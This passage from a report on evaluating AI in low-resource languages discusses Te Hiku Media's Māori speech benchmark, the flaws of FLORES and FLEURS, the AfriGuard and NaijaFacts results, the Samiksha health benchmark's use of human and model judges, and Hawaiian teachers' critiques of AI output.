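Te Hiku has its own Māori benchmark, which includes recordings of elders who grew up speaking the language. As Te Hiku's recogniser got better at transcribing these elders, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest that this is because FLEURS contains no such speech. The recogniser may also have become worse at transcribing formal sentences read aloud, which would be a loss, though a small one for a broadcaster that wants to transcribe interviews.

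Word error rate can mislead even when the recordings are good. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) compares recognition systems of the same design in English and Yorùbá. The best had a word error rate of 51% in English and 79% in Yorùbá. When the researchers counted errors in the features that make up each sound, the rates were almost the same, at 14% and 15%. One wrong vowel or tone mark makes the whole word count as wrong, and Yorùbá has many places to make such a mistake. Some of these mistakes are serious because tone distinguishes words in Yorùbá, and the system got 37% of the tones wrong. But a developer who saw only the 79% would not know whether to work on tones or start again.

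The rate can exceed 100% because extra words add to the errors but not to N. One system reached 106% in Uneme, a Nigerian language.

### Foreign topics, missing varieties and small samples

Even an excellent translator has trouble with some FLORES sentences. The Jinghpaw reviewer knew of no widely accepted term for a tennis "net point" or a motor-racing "pit stop", and there was no native word for "spring" because the Jinghpaw-speaking region doesn't have four seasons. A translator has to invent a term, and a model that uses a different one loses points. Taguchi and colleagues also trained Jinghpaw translation models on good, natural text. The models did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on a separate test with more relevant content, so a developer who relied on FLORES+ might have thrown away the better training data.

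Models can also earn points without translating. Taguchi and colleagues wrote a program that copied the names of people and places from the English sentence and filled the rest with the word "dummy", and it still scored above zero.

A benchmark usually includes only one variety of a language, even if the language has several. Tsonga in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique share a language code, and FLORES+ had only the South African variety. In *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026) had native speakers translate the same sentences into Xichangana. They then compared the same Google Translate output with both references, scoring how much of the wording matched on a scale from 0 to 100. The output scored 22.4 against the Tsonga reference and 7.1 against the Xichangana one.

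Spelling accounts for part of this drop. Xichangana regularly has "sv" where Tsonga has "sw", and a Mozambican reader might well forgive the difference. The two translations also differ in vocabulary and grammar, and independent translators never choose exactly the same words. Ali and colleagues accept that an automatic score can't establish whether speakers would find the output acceptable. But a Mozambican hospital that chose a system by its Tsonga score would have little evidence of how well it handles the patients' language.

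Whether local content makes a test fairer depends on who picks it. Visitors may find a country's landmarks, costumes and famous dishes more typical than its residents do. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural knowledge of eight Southeast Asian countries, using Wikipedia topics that include landmarks, clothing and cuisine. In one item, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the model has to know that this is a kind of durian. GPT-5.2 wrote the items, which increases the risk of an outsider's view. To reduce that risk, 27 reviewers from the eight countries checked them. The reviewers changed about 9% of the answers and rated the final items 4.47 out of 5 for cultural relevance, which suggests that local reviewers can correct much of the problem.

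However, the low scores on SEA-NLI partly result from its design. The developers discarded or rewrote items that two simpler programs could solve, and only 2% of items passed the first round. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the whole difference between a model's scores on these items and on an ordinary English test to a cultural gap.

Small samples are a more basic problem. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology built *Inspect India Evals* (2026), six tests covering subjects such as harmful requests, social bias and factual knowledge in up to 16 languages. The pilot used five questions for most tests, and five per language for factual knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in English and 60% in Gujarati, a difference almost certainly due to chance.

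All five models in the pilot refused every harmful request in the multilingual safety test, but each model received only five requests. A model that refuses only 60% of the time would refuse five in a row about 8% of the time. The ministry describes the results as preliminary and recommends at least 50 questions per test. Its summary is also less precise than its data, giving the two best models 80% each on a combined fairness index while the results list 83.1% and 76.6%.

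### How many languages have a test

Most low-resource languages don't have even a flawed benchmark. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, collected the following figures for Africa:

| | African languages |
|---|---|
| Spoken | 2,144 |
| With any speech recognition | at least 150 |
| In any language-technology benchmark | fewer than 80 |
| In a language model built for the region | 20 |

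At least 70 African languages therefore have speech recognition but do not appear in any of the benchmarks Marivate counted.

Coverage is no better elsewhere. The main Southeast Asian collection covers 36 of about 1,300 languages, and a large South Asian benchmark covers 29 of about 800. In the Americas, benchmarks cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 Indigenous languages. These counts somewhat overstate coverage, because a language counts as covered if it appears in one benchmark for one task. A language with a translation test may have no test for medical questions or safety.

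### Is the gap closing?

The gap is closing for some of Africa's largest languages, mainly in the strongest models. Recent scores for smaller languages and regional varieties are either much lower or missing.

AfroBench covers 64 African languages. The strongest proprietary model on it, GPT-4o from 2024, averaged 59%. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) used a smaller version, with 14 languages and seven tasks, to test GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which were no longer new by then. On average, every model did better in English than in the African languages. But Gemini 2.0 was about as good at identifying the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. This is one of the easier tasks, because a few familiar words are often enough to guess the topic.

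*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight more recent models a harder test, with 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health statistics. Native speakers wrote the questions in Nigerian languages and then translated them into English, the reverse of the usual order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The last one listed, N-ATLaS, is a small model adapted to Nigerian languages.

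| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 did about as well in Hausa and Igbo as in English. Its small lead in Igbo is within the margin of error, which is about nine points either way for a score of around 30% on 100 questions. Mistral Large 3 lost most of its accuracy outside English and Pidgin, so the size of the language gap depends heavily on which model people can afford or access.

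Equal scores in English and Yorùbá are less impressive when both are low. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 got between 66% and 79% on matching questions about the United States and the United Kingdom in English, so they mostly lacked knowledge about Nigeria. Averaged over all eight models, asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered scores by nine points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the American and British ones. The language gap looks small on questions about Nigerian statistics partly because the models already got most of them wrong in English.

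Afolabi and colleagues also let the models read the question in a Nigerian language and answer in English, which changed the average score by less than two points. They conclude that when a model fails in Yorùbá, it doesn't know the fact. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the model still had to understand the question in Yorùbá, and the same models did better when they read it in English.

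The test is also narrow, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. In a larger English-only test on all 54 African countries, the best model correctly answered 96% of the culture questions and 98% of the politics questions, but only 26% of the statistics questions. The Nigerian scores therefore don't show that frontier models know little about Africa.

Safety scores follow a similar pattern. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages, including Hausa, Wolof and Oromo. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for safety in the African languages and 98.8 in English. For language quality, it scored 86.2 in the African languages and 99.0 in English. The much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 for safety in the African languages and 76.0 in English. Its language quality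 scores were 8.4 and 74.1.

A model that writes a language this poorly can look safer than it is. If someone asks it for something dangerous in Wolof, it may produce a garbled reply that helps nobody, which would count as a success in a simple tally of harmful answers. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". If the next version of the model writes better Wolof without learning to refuse, it could become more dangerous.

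The AfriGuard scores also have weaknesses. An AI model wrote the requests in English and Google's software translated them, although native speakers checked the translations. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, made by the same company as the top-scoring model. Human reviewers checked a sample of its judgements, but I expect the ranking of the strongest models to be less reliable than the large gap between them and the small models.

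The gap is wider in speech recognition. *FireRedAudio* (2026) reports FLEURS results from August 2026 in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 3% in English and an average of 18% over all 102 languages. That average includes the Māori recordings that Te Hiku had criticised two years earlier, so it probably counts some of the speakers' reading mistakes as the model's errors.

A model that translates well into one language variety may do worse in a neighbouring variety. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 21.4 points in Tsonga, nearly matching Google Translate, but 7.5 when they explicitly asked it for Xichangana. A much smaller open model reached 12.9 after they trained it on a modest amount of Xichangana text.

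There is less evidence for Indian and Indigenous American languages. *Inspect India Evals* covers only small open models, so it doesn't show how the strongest ones perform. Much of the testing for Indigenous languages of the Americas happens in the AmericasNLP workshop's research contests. The 2021, 2023 and 2024 contests were about translation, but *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (2026) describes an entry in the 2026 contest, where the task was to caption pictures. Because the tasks differ, their scores can't be combined into a trend.

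Other languages are only now getting a first test. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing models in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. The models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, as well as smaller ones that could run on a local machine. Two of the best-known open translation systems don't list either language as supported, so these languages have no earlier score to measure progress against.

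## What happens when a language community builds its own test?

Te Taumata is a speech recognition benchmark for te reo Māori that Te Hiku Media built from its own radio archive. Te Hiku decided who speaks in the test, how to spell what they say and which kind of speech matters most. Te Hiku also built the recogniser that it tests, so it is hard to tell whether a rising score means the recogniser is better overall or just better suited to the archive.

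### How Te Hiku made the test

Te Hiku belongs to five tribes of New Zealand's far north, and its elders asked it to build ethical and culturally appropriate tools. In the 1990s it began broadcasting interviews with native-speaking elders in a programme called "the Māori language hour", mainly so listeners could hear how the elders spoke. Te Hiku has since digitised these and many other recordings.

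Duncan and colleagues write that the staff began transcribing the archive before they had agreed on spelling. Te Hiku's language experts then wrote guidelines on spelling, numbers, how closely to follow a speaker's exact words and where to look up unknown ones. One person transcribes each recording and a senior language expert reviews the transcript. If the audio is unclear, the two discuss what the speaker might have said and agree on an answer. By contrast, the reviewers of FLORES read only a fifth of its translations.

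The guidelines also define an utterance, the stretch of speech that counts as one test item. Elders speak slowly, and recognition software can mistake a pause for the end of a sentence, so the transcribers kept each complete thought together. Younger speakers run their sentences together, which made the recordings harder to divide. Many items are only one or two words, such as *āe* (yes), because people in an interview often just agree.

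Te Hiku then chose speakers for several sub-tests:

| Sub-test | Speakers | Type of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Native Sound | 4, all born before 1930 | Māori, from people who grew up with little English at home |
| Contemporary | 3 women and 3 men, two of them under 30 | Māori, from later learners and from people who learnt it as children through revival programmes |
| New Zealand English | 4 women and 4 men | English with "true Kiwi accents" |
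| Bilingual | 3 women and 10 men | Switching between Māori and English, mostly at community meetings |

Some of the four elders had public roles in education, broadcasting or politics, and others spoke the informal language of the home. They talk about their childhoods, forgotten plants for treating pain, and going overseas to war. The younger speakers discuss politics, entertainment, healthcare and education.

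The table accounts for 31 speakers, while Duncan and colleagues count 37. Their results list two contemporary groups and a second bilingual set, which may explain the difference.

### Is it a bigger test than FLEURS?

Te Taumata is larger than the Māori part of FLEURS by every count:

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Sentences without repeats | 4,588 | 421 |
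| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Distinct words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

The number of speakers is probably the most important difference. If one of the four FLEURS speakers reads badly, this can affect about a quarter of the test.

Te Taumata's vocabulary isn't unusually rich for its size. A longer text nearly always contains more distinct words, and FLEURS has only 421 different sentences, each recorded about three times. Judging by their average length, these sentences contain roughly 10,700 words. Te Taumata has about eight times as much text but only three times as many distinct words, some of which are English because the count includes the English and bilingual recordings. A less varied vocabulary is normal for conversation, in which people repeat themselves more than encyclopedia writers do.

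### Why elders' speech came first

Te Hiku considers Native Sound its most important sub-test. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explains why in NIRS's *Maori led program shows how AI can keep indigenous languages alive*. He distinguishes the natural evolution of a language from assimilation, and wants to remove the influence of English on how Māori sounds. Speakers born before 1930 are the closest available model of that sound. Duncan and colleagues call these speakers' Māori "aspirational" for second-language learners.

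This is a good target for transcribing an archive of elders' speech, or for a tool that teaches pronunciation. It is less obviously right for dictation, which has to work for people as they actually speak. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that later learners and younger first-language speakers are the largest groups and the most likely users. When Te Hiku improved its results on Native Sound, its results for younger first-language speakers and for bilingual speech became slightly worse. The team accepted this because the language community had prioritised the elders' sound.

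The developer of a dictation app for teenagers could reasonably make the opposite choice. But a benchmark with a single average score also involves such a choice, because the people with the most recorded speech influence the average most. Te Hiku's separate scores at least let its team see what it was giving up.

### The results up to 2024

The word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser on Te Taumata fell from 27% for the first version to 10% in 2024. Over the same period, Te Hiku increased the training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours and changed the type of model, so the improvement has more than one cause.

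The overall rate doesn't show how accuracy differs between types of speech. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that the recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for bilingual speech. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the system makes more than twice as many mistakes when people switch languages, which Māori speakers often do.

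Duncan and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's Whisper and a Māori version of Meta's MMS on Te Taumata. Whisper has 1,550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), MMS has 1,000 million and Te Hiku's recogniser has 120 million. In RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), Jones says Te Hiku's tools recognise Māori better than those of the big technology companies, and attributes this to good data, relationships and the team's expertise.

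Te Hiku's recogniser could be expected to win on Te Taumata, because it had learnt from transcripts that follow Te Hiku's guidelines and its competitors had not. For example, the guidelines require numbers to be written as numerals, so a competitor that recognises a number correctly but writes it as a word loses a point, unless the scoring program treats the two as equal. Te Hiku itself complains that FLEURS penalises good recognisers in a similar way, for not matching somebody else's Māori.

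Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private, so companies that want to advertise their Māori speech recognition have to use another test. The speech company ElevenLabs reports a word error rate of 15.6% for its Scribe v1 on the Māori part of FLEURS, against 36.5% for Whisper Large v3. Neither figure is comparable with Te Hiku's 10%, because the tests contain different speech. A school choosing between Scribe and Te Hiku's recogniser would need to try both on its own recordings.

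### The model that Te Hiku held back

Te Hiku judges new versions by more than their word error rate, even on its own test. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how two or three language specialists read the transcripts while three or four engineers look at the numbers. The two groups then meet to decide whether a new version is ready.

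One version tended to lose text when a second person started speaking in an interview. The specialists made a 60-minute test for this fault from radio news items, each about four minutes long with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers then trained a new version on joined recordings of different speakers. It handled changes of speaker better and had a lower word error rate.

But the specialists noticed that it had started misspelling some words spoken with a far-north pronunciation. Native speakers there often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had spelt such words correctly, but the new one wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which means nothing, although *haka* on its own is a dance.

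Te Hiku refused to release this version, despite its better score, until it had fixed the problem. The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense, but the specialists did not think this was serious enough to delay a release because either word produced a grammatical sentence. A word error rate counts both kinds of mistake equally. Leoni and colleagues suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the recogniser to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial bilingual speech, which fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further.

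An engineer who didn't know Māori would have released the higher-scoring version. This is probably the best evidence for community control of testing, and it depends more on having fluent reviewers than on owning a benchmark.

### Why did the recogniser get worse on FLEURS?

As Te Hiku's recogniser improved on Native Sound, it did worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the lack of elders' speech in FLEURS, but that would explain only why the score did not improve, not why it got worse.

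The mistakes in FLEURS don't fully explain the decline either. If a reference answer has a wrong macron, every recogniser that spells the word correctly loses a point, including the older version. The mistakes would cause a decline only if the older version happened to match more of them. This could have happened with pronunciation. Two of the four FLEURS speakers pronounce Māori poorly, and training on elders may have made the recogniser less accurate on such speech. If so, it may also have become worse at transcribing learners.

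The recogniser may instead have adapted to Te Hiku's archive, which supplied both the test and much of the training data. Common word pairs in Te Taumata include far-north place names and phrases about tribal radio, while those in FLEURS include international place names. A recogniser trained on thousands of hours of local radio may be good at the first and poor at the second. Duncan and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the test's speakers out of the training data. If the recogniser was trained on other interviews with the same four elders, Native Sound would partly measure how well it had adapted to their voices, a weakness Meta's Bible test also had.

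The decline itself may be small or accidental. Duncan and colleagues' graph shows only two versions of Te Hiku's recogniser, without margins of error. If it is real, the following tests would help to explain it:

| Run both versions on | If FLEURS is to blame | If the recogniser adapted to the archive |
|---|---|---|
| FLEURS recordings with accurate new transcripts | The decline disappears | The decline remains |
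| Elders of the same generation from another archive | The newer version does better | The newer version does little or no better |
| New, well-written Māori sentences that fluent speakers read aloud | The newer version does at least as well | The newer version does worse |

Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the results would be mixed. Te Hiku could also retrain the recogniser without recordings of the four elders and see how much its Native Sound score drops.

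A simpler step would be to publish how much of the test is new to the recogniser. *Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports this for SENĆOŦEN, an Indigenous language of British Columbia. Its best system had a word error rate of 19.34% on a test in which 57% of the words were outside the system's vocabulary. Te Hiku could report the equivalent percentage for its own test, and the number of speakers who appear in both training and test, without releasing any recordings.

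Some of the necessary recordings already exist. University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) announced a plan to run Te Hiku's tool on a separate archive of Māori and Pacific sound, including other dialects, poorer recordings, chants and songs, and to compare the output with human transcripts. No results appear to be public. This test would be inconclusive unless it also included an older version of the tool, since a poor result on old songs could simply mean that old songs are difficult.

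How much this matters depends on the use. Te Hiku's community has asked for captions and for transcripts of the archive, and a recogniser adapted to the archive suits those tasks. The adaptation becomes a problem when another tribe or a national broadcaster relies on the 10% figure. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026), which discusses Akan, a language of Ghana, similarly concludes that developers should test a recogniser for each subject, style and purpose instead of relying on one benchmark score.

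### Regional and male bias

Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Taumata favours the Māori spoken in the far north. According to 1News' *What is real?* (2025), speakers in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, say *w'akarongo* where a far-north speaker says *hakarongo*. A speech recogniser could therefore pass Te Hiku's checks and still fail for speakers in Taranaki.

They also acknowledge that men do more of the talking in the English and bilingual parts. The Māori part is nearly balanced, with about 2.1 hours of speech by women and 2.3 by men. The English part has four speakers of each sex, but only about 0.4 hours of speech by women and 1.5 by men. The bilingual part has roughly one hour by women and 3.2 by men. Te Hiku took the bilingual speech from gatherings, including ones on *marae* (communal meeting grounds), where men usually do most of the speaking. The recordings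 reflect that custom accurately, but a low average error rate on this part could hide poor results for women. Reporting separate error rates for men and women would reveal any such gap.

Te Hiku has since tried to cover more dialects. In September 2024, the public broadcaster RNZ announced an agreement under which it and the national audiovisual archive, Ngā Taonga, give Te Hiku access to old broadcasts for training. One of their conditions is a review of whether the tools get better at dialects and at names no longer in use. The partners should keep some of these recordings out of training to preserve a good source of independent test speech.

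### Later work and other communities' tests

Te Hiku does not appear to have published new scores on Te Taumata since 2024, but it has extended its work to other tools and languages. UH Hilo (2025) describes Te Hiku's part in Lauleo, a project that collects recordings of Hawaiian. Te Hiku is also helping to develop a pronunciation tool (University of Auckland, *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost*, 2025) and supports a system that recognises emotions in Māori speech (University of Auckland, *Māori speech emotion recognition technology in development*, 2025).

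It is hard to find another AI benchmark that an Indigenous community clearly owns. The closest comparison is a set of Hawaiian-language school tests, which assess pupils, not AI. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes how the community owns the assessment data and requires all work on the tests, from writing the questions to checking them statistically, to be done in Hawaiian. This protects the language's authority, but few people know both Hawaiian and the statistics of testing, so the questions had rarely been checked systematically. The team tried using language models in a closed system to help. Te Hiku also depends on a few experts, and two or three people who choose, transcribe and judge the same recordings may share the same blind spots.

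A smaller community could start on a smaller scale. Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform on which speakers translate sentences and record speech, elders lead the review, and the community governs the data. So far the data is being collected to build tools, but the community could set aside all the contributions of some speakers for a test before anyone trains a model on them.

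Some tests do not need a large archive. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built an artificial voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori from less than eight hours of good recordings. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that a professional language evaluator rated the voice's naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness, and that 68 fluent speakers listened to both human and artificial speech. Finding 68 fluent listeners is feasible for many languages, but not for one with only a few dozen speakers.

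## What changes when local people set the criteria?

Most language communities have no equivalent of Te Hiku. More often, outside researchers run the study and ask local people what a good answer looks like. In India, the Samiksha team took advice from health organisations and paid native speakers to write questions and rate answers. In Hawai'i, university researchers asked schoolteachers what AI gets wrong about Hawaiian culture and what tools would help them catch these errors. Local people changed what both teams looked for but could not overrule the researchers.

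The Samiksha pilot covered Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, which each have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers and do not belong to an Indigenous people in the sense of the UN Declaration. Hawaiian, by contrast, is the language of the Kānaka Maoli, or Native Hawaiians, so a study of it also raises the question of Indigenous authority.

### How the Samiksha pilot worked

Three organisations ran the pilot between June and August 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project, a New York group that promotes public involvement in AI, devised the community-centred design. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers digital work to people on low incomes, recruited the workers and collected the data. Microsoft Research India advised on method.

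For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran a chatbot. Besides correct facts, the organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering and not to diagnose serious diseases with confidence. One said that if a woman's family opposes her taking up new training, a chatbot should not simply tell her to ignore them. The organisations disagreed about how accurate answers had to be. One would accept a reassuring but slightly misleading answer if it sent the person to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete and accurate answers with references.

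The researchers condensed these interviews into eight topics and four criteria. Fifteen data workers then wrote 810 health questions, split evenly among the three languages, and adapted another 260 from the English logs of a working chatbot. Some of their questions are unlikely to appear in a translated medical exam, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue, whether wearing jeans at night makes women less fertile, and how to complain about a public health centre that demands money.

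The examples that the workers received also influenced them. After reading a sample question about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites.

The team put about half of the questions to three models: Qwen3 from China, Sarvam-M from India and Meta's Llama 3.1. Twenty-three native speakers, including 12 of the question writers, rated the answers. For each criterion they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no":

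- Clarity and fluency: is the language clear, correct and easy to understand?
- Helpfulness and relevance: does the answer address the question and provide useful information?
- Accuracy: does the information seem trustworthy and correct, judging by general knowledge?
- Completeness and conciseness: is there enough detail without repetition?

These criteria could have come from almost any chatbot test. They leave out the organisations' most distinctive advice, about family circumstances and asking for details. A chatbot that followed this advice by replying with a question might even have lost points for not addressing the user's question. In the slides *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram, one of the Microsoft researchers, describes the criteria as coming from the organisations and "expanded by us", though "simplified" might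 be more accurate.

The raters had more freedom in a second exercise, because they got no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They saw two answers to the same question, picked the one they preferred, and explained their choice in a voice recording.

The workers knew their languages and local customs, but they did not represent everyone a health chatbot might serve. The 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, 14 had a university education, and all used chatbots regularly. An older villager with little schooling might ask different questions and find different answers clear.

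### Did model judges agree with people?

Two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, scored the same answers. The researchers included Sarvam-M to check whether it would favour its own answers. It did not, at least in the pairwise comparisons, where it gave Qwen3 the highest win rate.

When scoring answers one at a time, both model judges gave nearly all of them close to full marks. People gave lower scores that varied more. The overall ranking was still similar, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last.

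Human raters and GPT-4o disagreed more clearly in the pairwise comparisons. Human raters strongly preferred Qwen3 in Hindi and Kannada and slightly preferred it in Malayalam, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M in all three languages. Every judge put Llama last. A clinic could therefore have relied on GPT-4o to rule out Llama, but using it to choose between the other two would have led the clinic to the model that human raters liked less.

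Hamna and colleagues used correlation to measure how closely judges agreed on individual answers. A correlation of 1 means two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The two model judges had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people, so a model judge's scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores.

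Agreement also depended on the criterion. For accuracy, the correlation with people was 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Sarvam-M. For helpfulness, it was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Hamna and colleagues conclude that people were more sensitive than the model judges to nuances of language, missing information and small factual differences. This is plausible, but the correlations alone cannot establish it. The researchers do not report how well human raters agreed with one another. If two people's ratings of the same answers had a correlation of only 0.2, then 0.13 would be fairly good for a machine. The narrow range of the model judges' scores also limits the correlation, since a judge that gives almost every answer full marks leaves little variation to compare. The human raters were not doctors, so their lower marks for accuracy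 are not necessarily more correct.

The leniency is better established. Sitaram reports that model judges "consistently over-estimate performance", citing both the pilot and the team's earlier work. For larger tests, Hamna and colleagues propose that model judges do the first sorting and people check the most important or risky cases. But a judge that gives nearly every answer a good rating will not be very good at identifying the ones people need to check.

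### The larger version of Samiksha

The organisers have since extended Samiksha to 11 languages, including Indian English, Hindi and Assamese. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports more than 25,000 questions in six domains and over 100,000 human ratings. The technical report *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, lists 23,785 questions in four domains (health, law, education and finance) and 150,000 human ratings. Sitaram's 2025 slides include agriculture and culture among the planned domains, so the higher question and domain counts may cover work that is not in the technical report.

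Fourteen civil-society organisations gave advice, without pay. The researchers also changed the criteria after the pilot:

| Pilot | Larger version |
|---|---|
| Clarity and fluency | Language: the rater ticks problems, such as spelling mistakes or a bad choice of words |
| Helpfulness and relevance; completeness and conciseness | Content: the rater ticks problems, such as repetition or missing details |
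| Accuracy | Trust: would the rater trust the answer completely, check it personally or want an expert to check it? |
| No equivalent | Local knowledge: does the answer show an understanding of the rater's local context? |

The local-knowledge criterion restores part of what the health organisations had asked for. It also produced the largest difference between models, with a gap of 0.30 between the best and the worst on a scale from 1 to 3.

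The trust criterion is harder to defend. The researchers reasonably dropped accuracy because the workers found it difficult to judge facts outside their expertise. But an answer now gets the highest mark if the rater would trust it completely, and a confident but wrong answer may well earn it. One of the health organisations had warned against chatbots that sound authoritative. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that experts reviewed a sample of the ratings and largely confirmed them, but it gives no figures. For medical and legal questions, an expert's accuracy score should probably appear next to the trust score.

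Human raters scored 14 models, and the overall average was 2.57. Qwen3-235B-Instruct came first with an average of 2.68, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, came last with about 2.43. Most models scored very close to the overall average, so the ranking in the middle means little. But GPT-5 also ranked last for language quality and trust, which a developer who looked only at English benchmarks would hardly have expected.

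AI companies have started to use the approach. Anthropic is building tests with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project in areas such as agriculture and law, with advice from Indian nonprofits. Anthropic says the results will inform its future models and that it plans to publish the tests. Karya sells ready-made evaluation benchmarks and lists Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the organisations that trust it. No company appears to have publicly reported changing a model because of a Samiksha result, although the Collective Intelligence Project reports "signals from AI labs" that the approach is useful.

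### What teachers in Hawai'i found wrong

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe four one-hour workshops they ran in March 2025 with 22 public school educators on O'ahu. The educators came from two elementary schools, one with a Hawaiian immersion programme. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and the state is also encouraging them to adopt AI. Fifteen of the 22 educators already used AI for teaching, mostly to plan lessons.

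The researchers showed them real output from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a conversation in which Captain Cook presents his voyages to Hawai'i as feats of navigation. The educators added problems from their own experience. Zhao and colleagues sorted these into five kinds:

| Problem | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Wrong facts | ChatGPT confused two stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about catching the sun |
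| Shallow references | Pineapples, which recall colonial plantations, appear where a local teacher would choose taro |
| Western accounts of history | The US government comes "to save the day", and Queen Lili'uokalani's view is missing |
| Too little diversity | A picture of a classroom shows only Polynesian children, though many local pupils are white |
| Culture as a thing of the past | A "modern" classroom looks like one from the 1980s |

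A standard benchmark could catch the first kind of problem if its designers knew the stories. The others are harder to turn into test items because no sentence has to be false, just as the arithmetic in a puzzle about pineapples can be correct.

The educators noticed different things. Some in the second workshop saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, and participants there had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that an image generator had drawn incorrectly. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the picture at once, and thought many teachers recently arrived from the mainland would use it "without thinking twice". A majority vote among local teachers might have approved the picture. The workshops gathered local opinion, which is not the same as the opinion of the Native Hawaiian people.

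### Tracing the genealogy of a source

The educators proposed three kinds of auditing tools for checking AI output for mistakes and bias. One would show which perspectives an answer includes and which it leaves out. Another would let teachers and pupils flag a suspicious passage and say what is wrong with it, partly as an exercise in critical thinking.

In the most original proposal, from the fourth workshop, a teacher would look up the sources related to an AI answer and find out who wrote each one, who taught that author, and who taught that author's teacher. One participant asked, "who was their *kumu*?", using the Hawaiian word for teacher.

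Readers use ordinary citations to trace a statement to its source and check whether it is true. Citations are less useful for a *mo'olelo*, a traditional story, or for a proverb, because practitioners interpret them differently and there may be no single correct version. The educators wanted to know whose interpretation they were reading and whether that person had learnt from someone they trusted. A benchmark with one reference answer would also be less useful for these stories and proverbs, because it would treat one interpretation as the correct one.

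The tool would be difficult to build. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which sources a language model used for an answer. Software could search for related sources instead, but the answer would not necessarily share their genealogy. A respected elder's name next to a chatbot's answer could then make the answer look more trustworthy than it is.

Someone would also have to collect and approve the sources, many of which are not online. Teachers in the immersion programme already hesitated to put their own materials online because hostile people might misuse them. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the collection on local machines and sharing it only within a trusted community. Their combined design, a browser extension, exists only as drawings, so nobody has tested whether it would help teachers catch more mistakes.

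### Why make auditing a community task?

Most auditing tools are for one person to examine an answer and report a problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that a community should do this together, and the workshops support their argument on several points.

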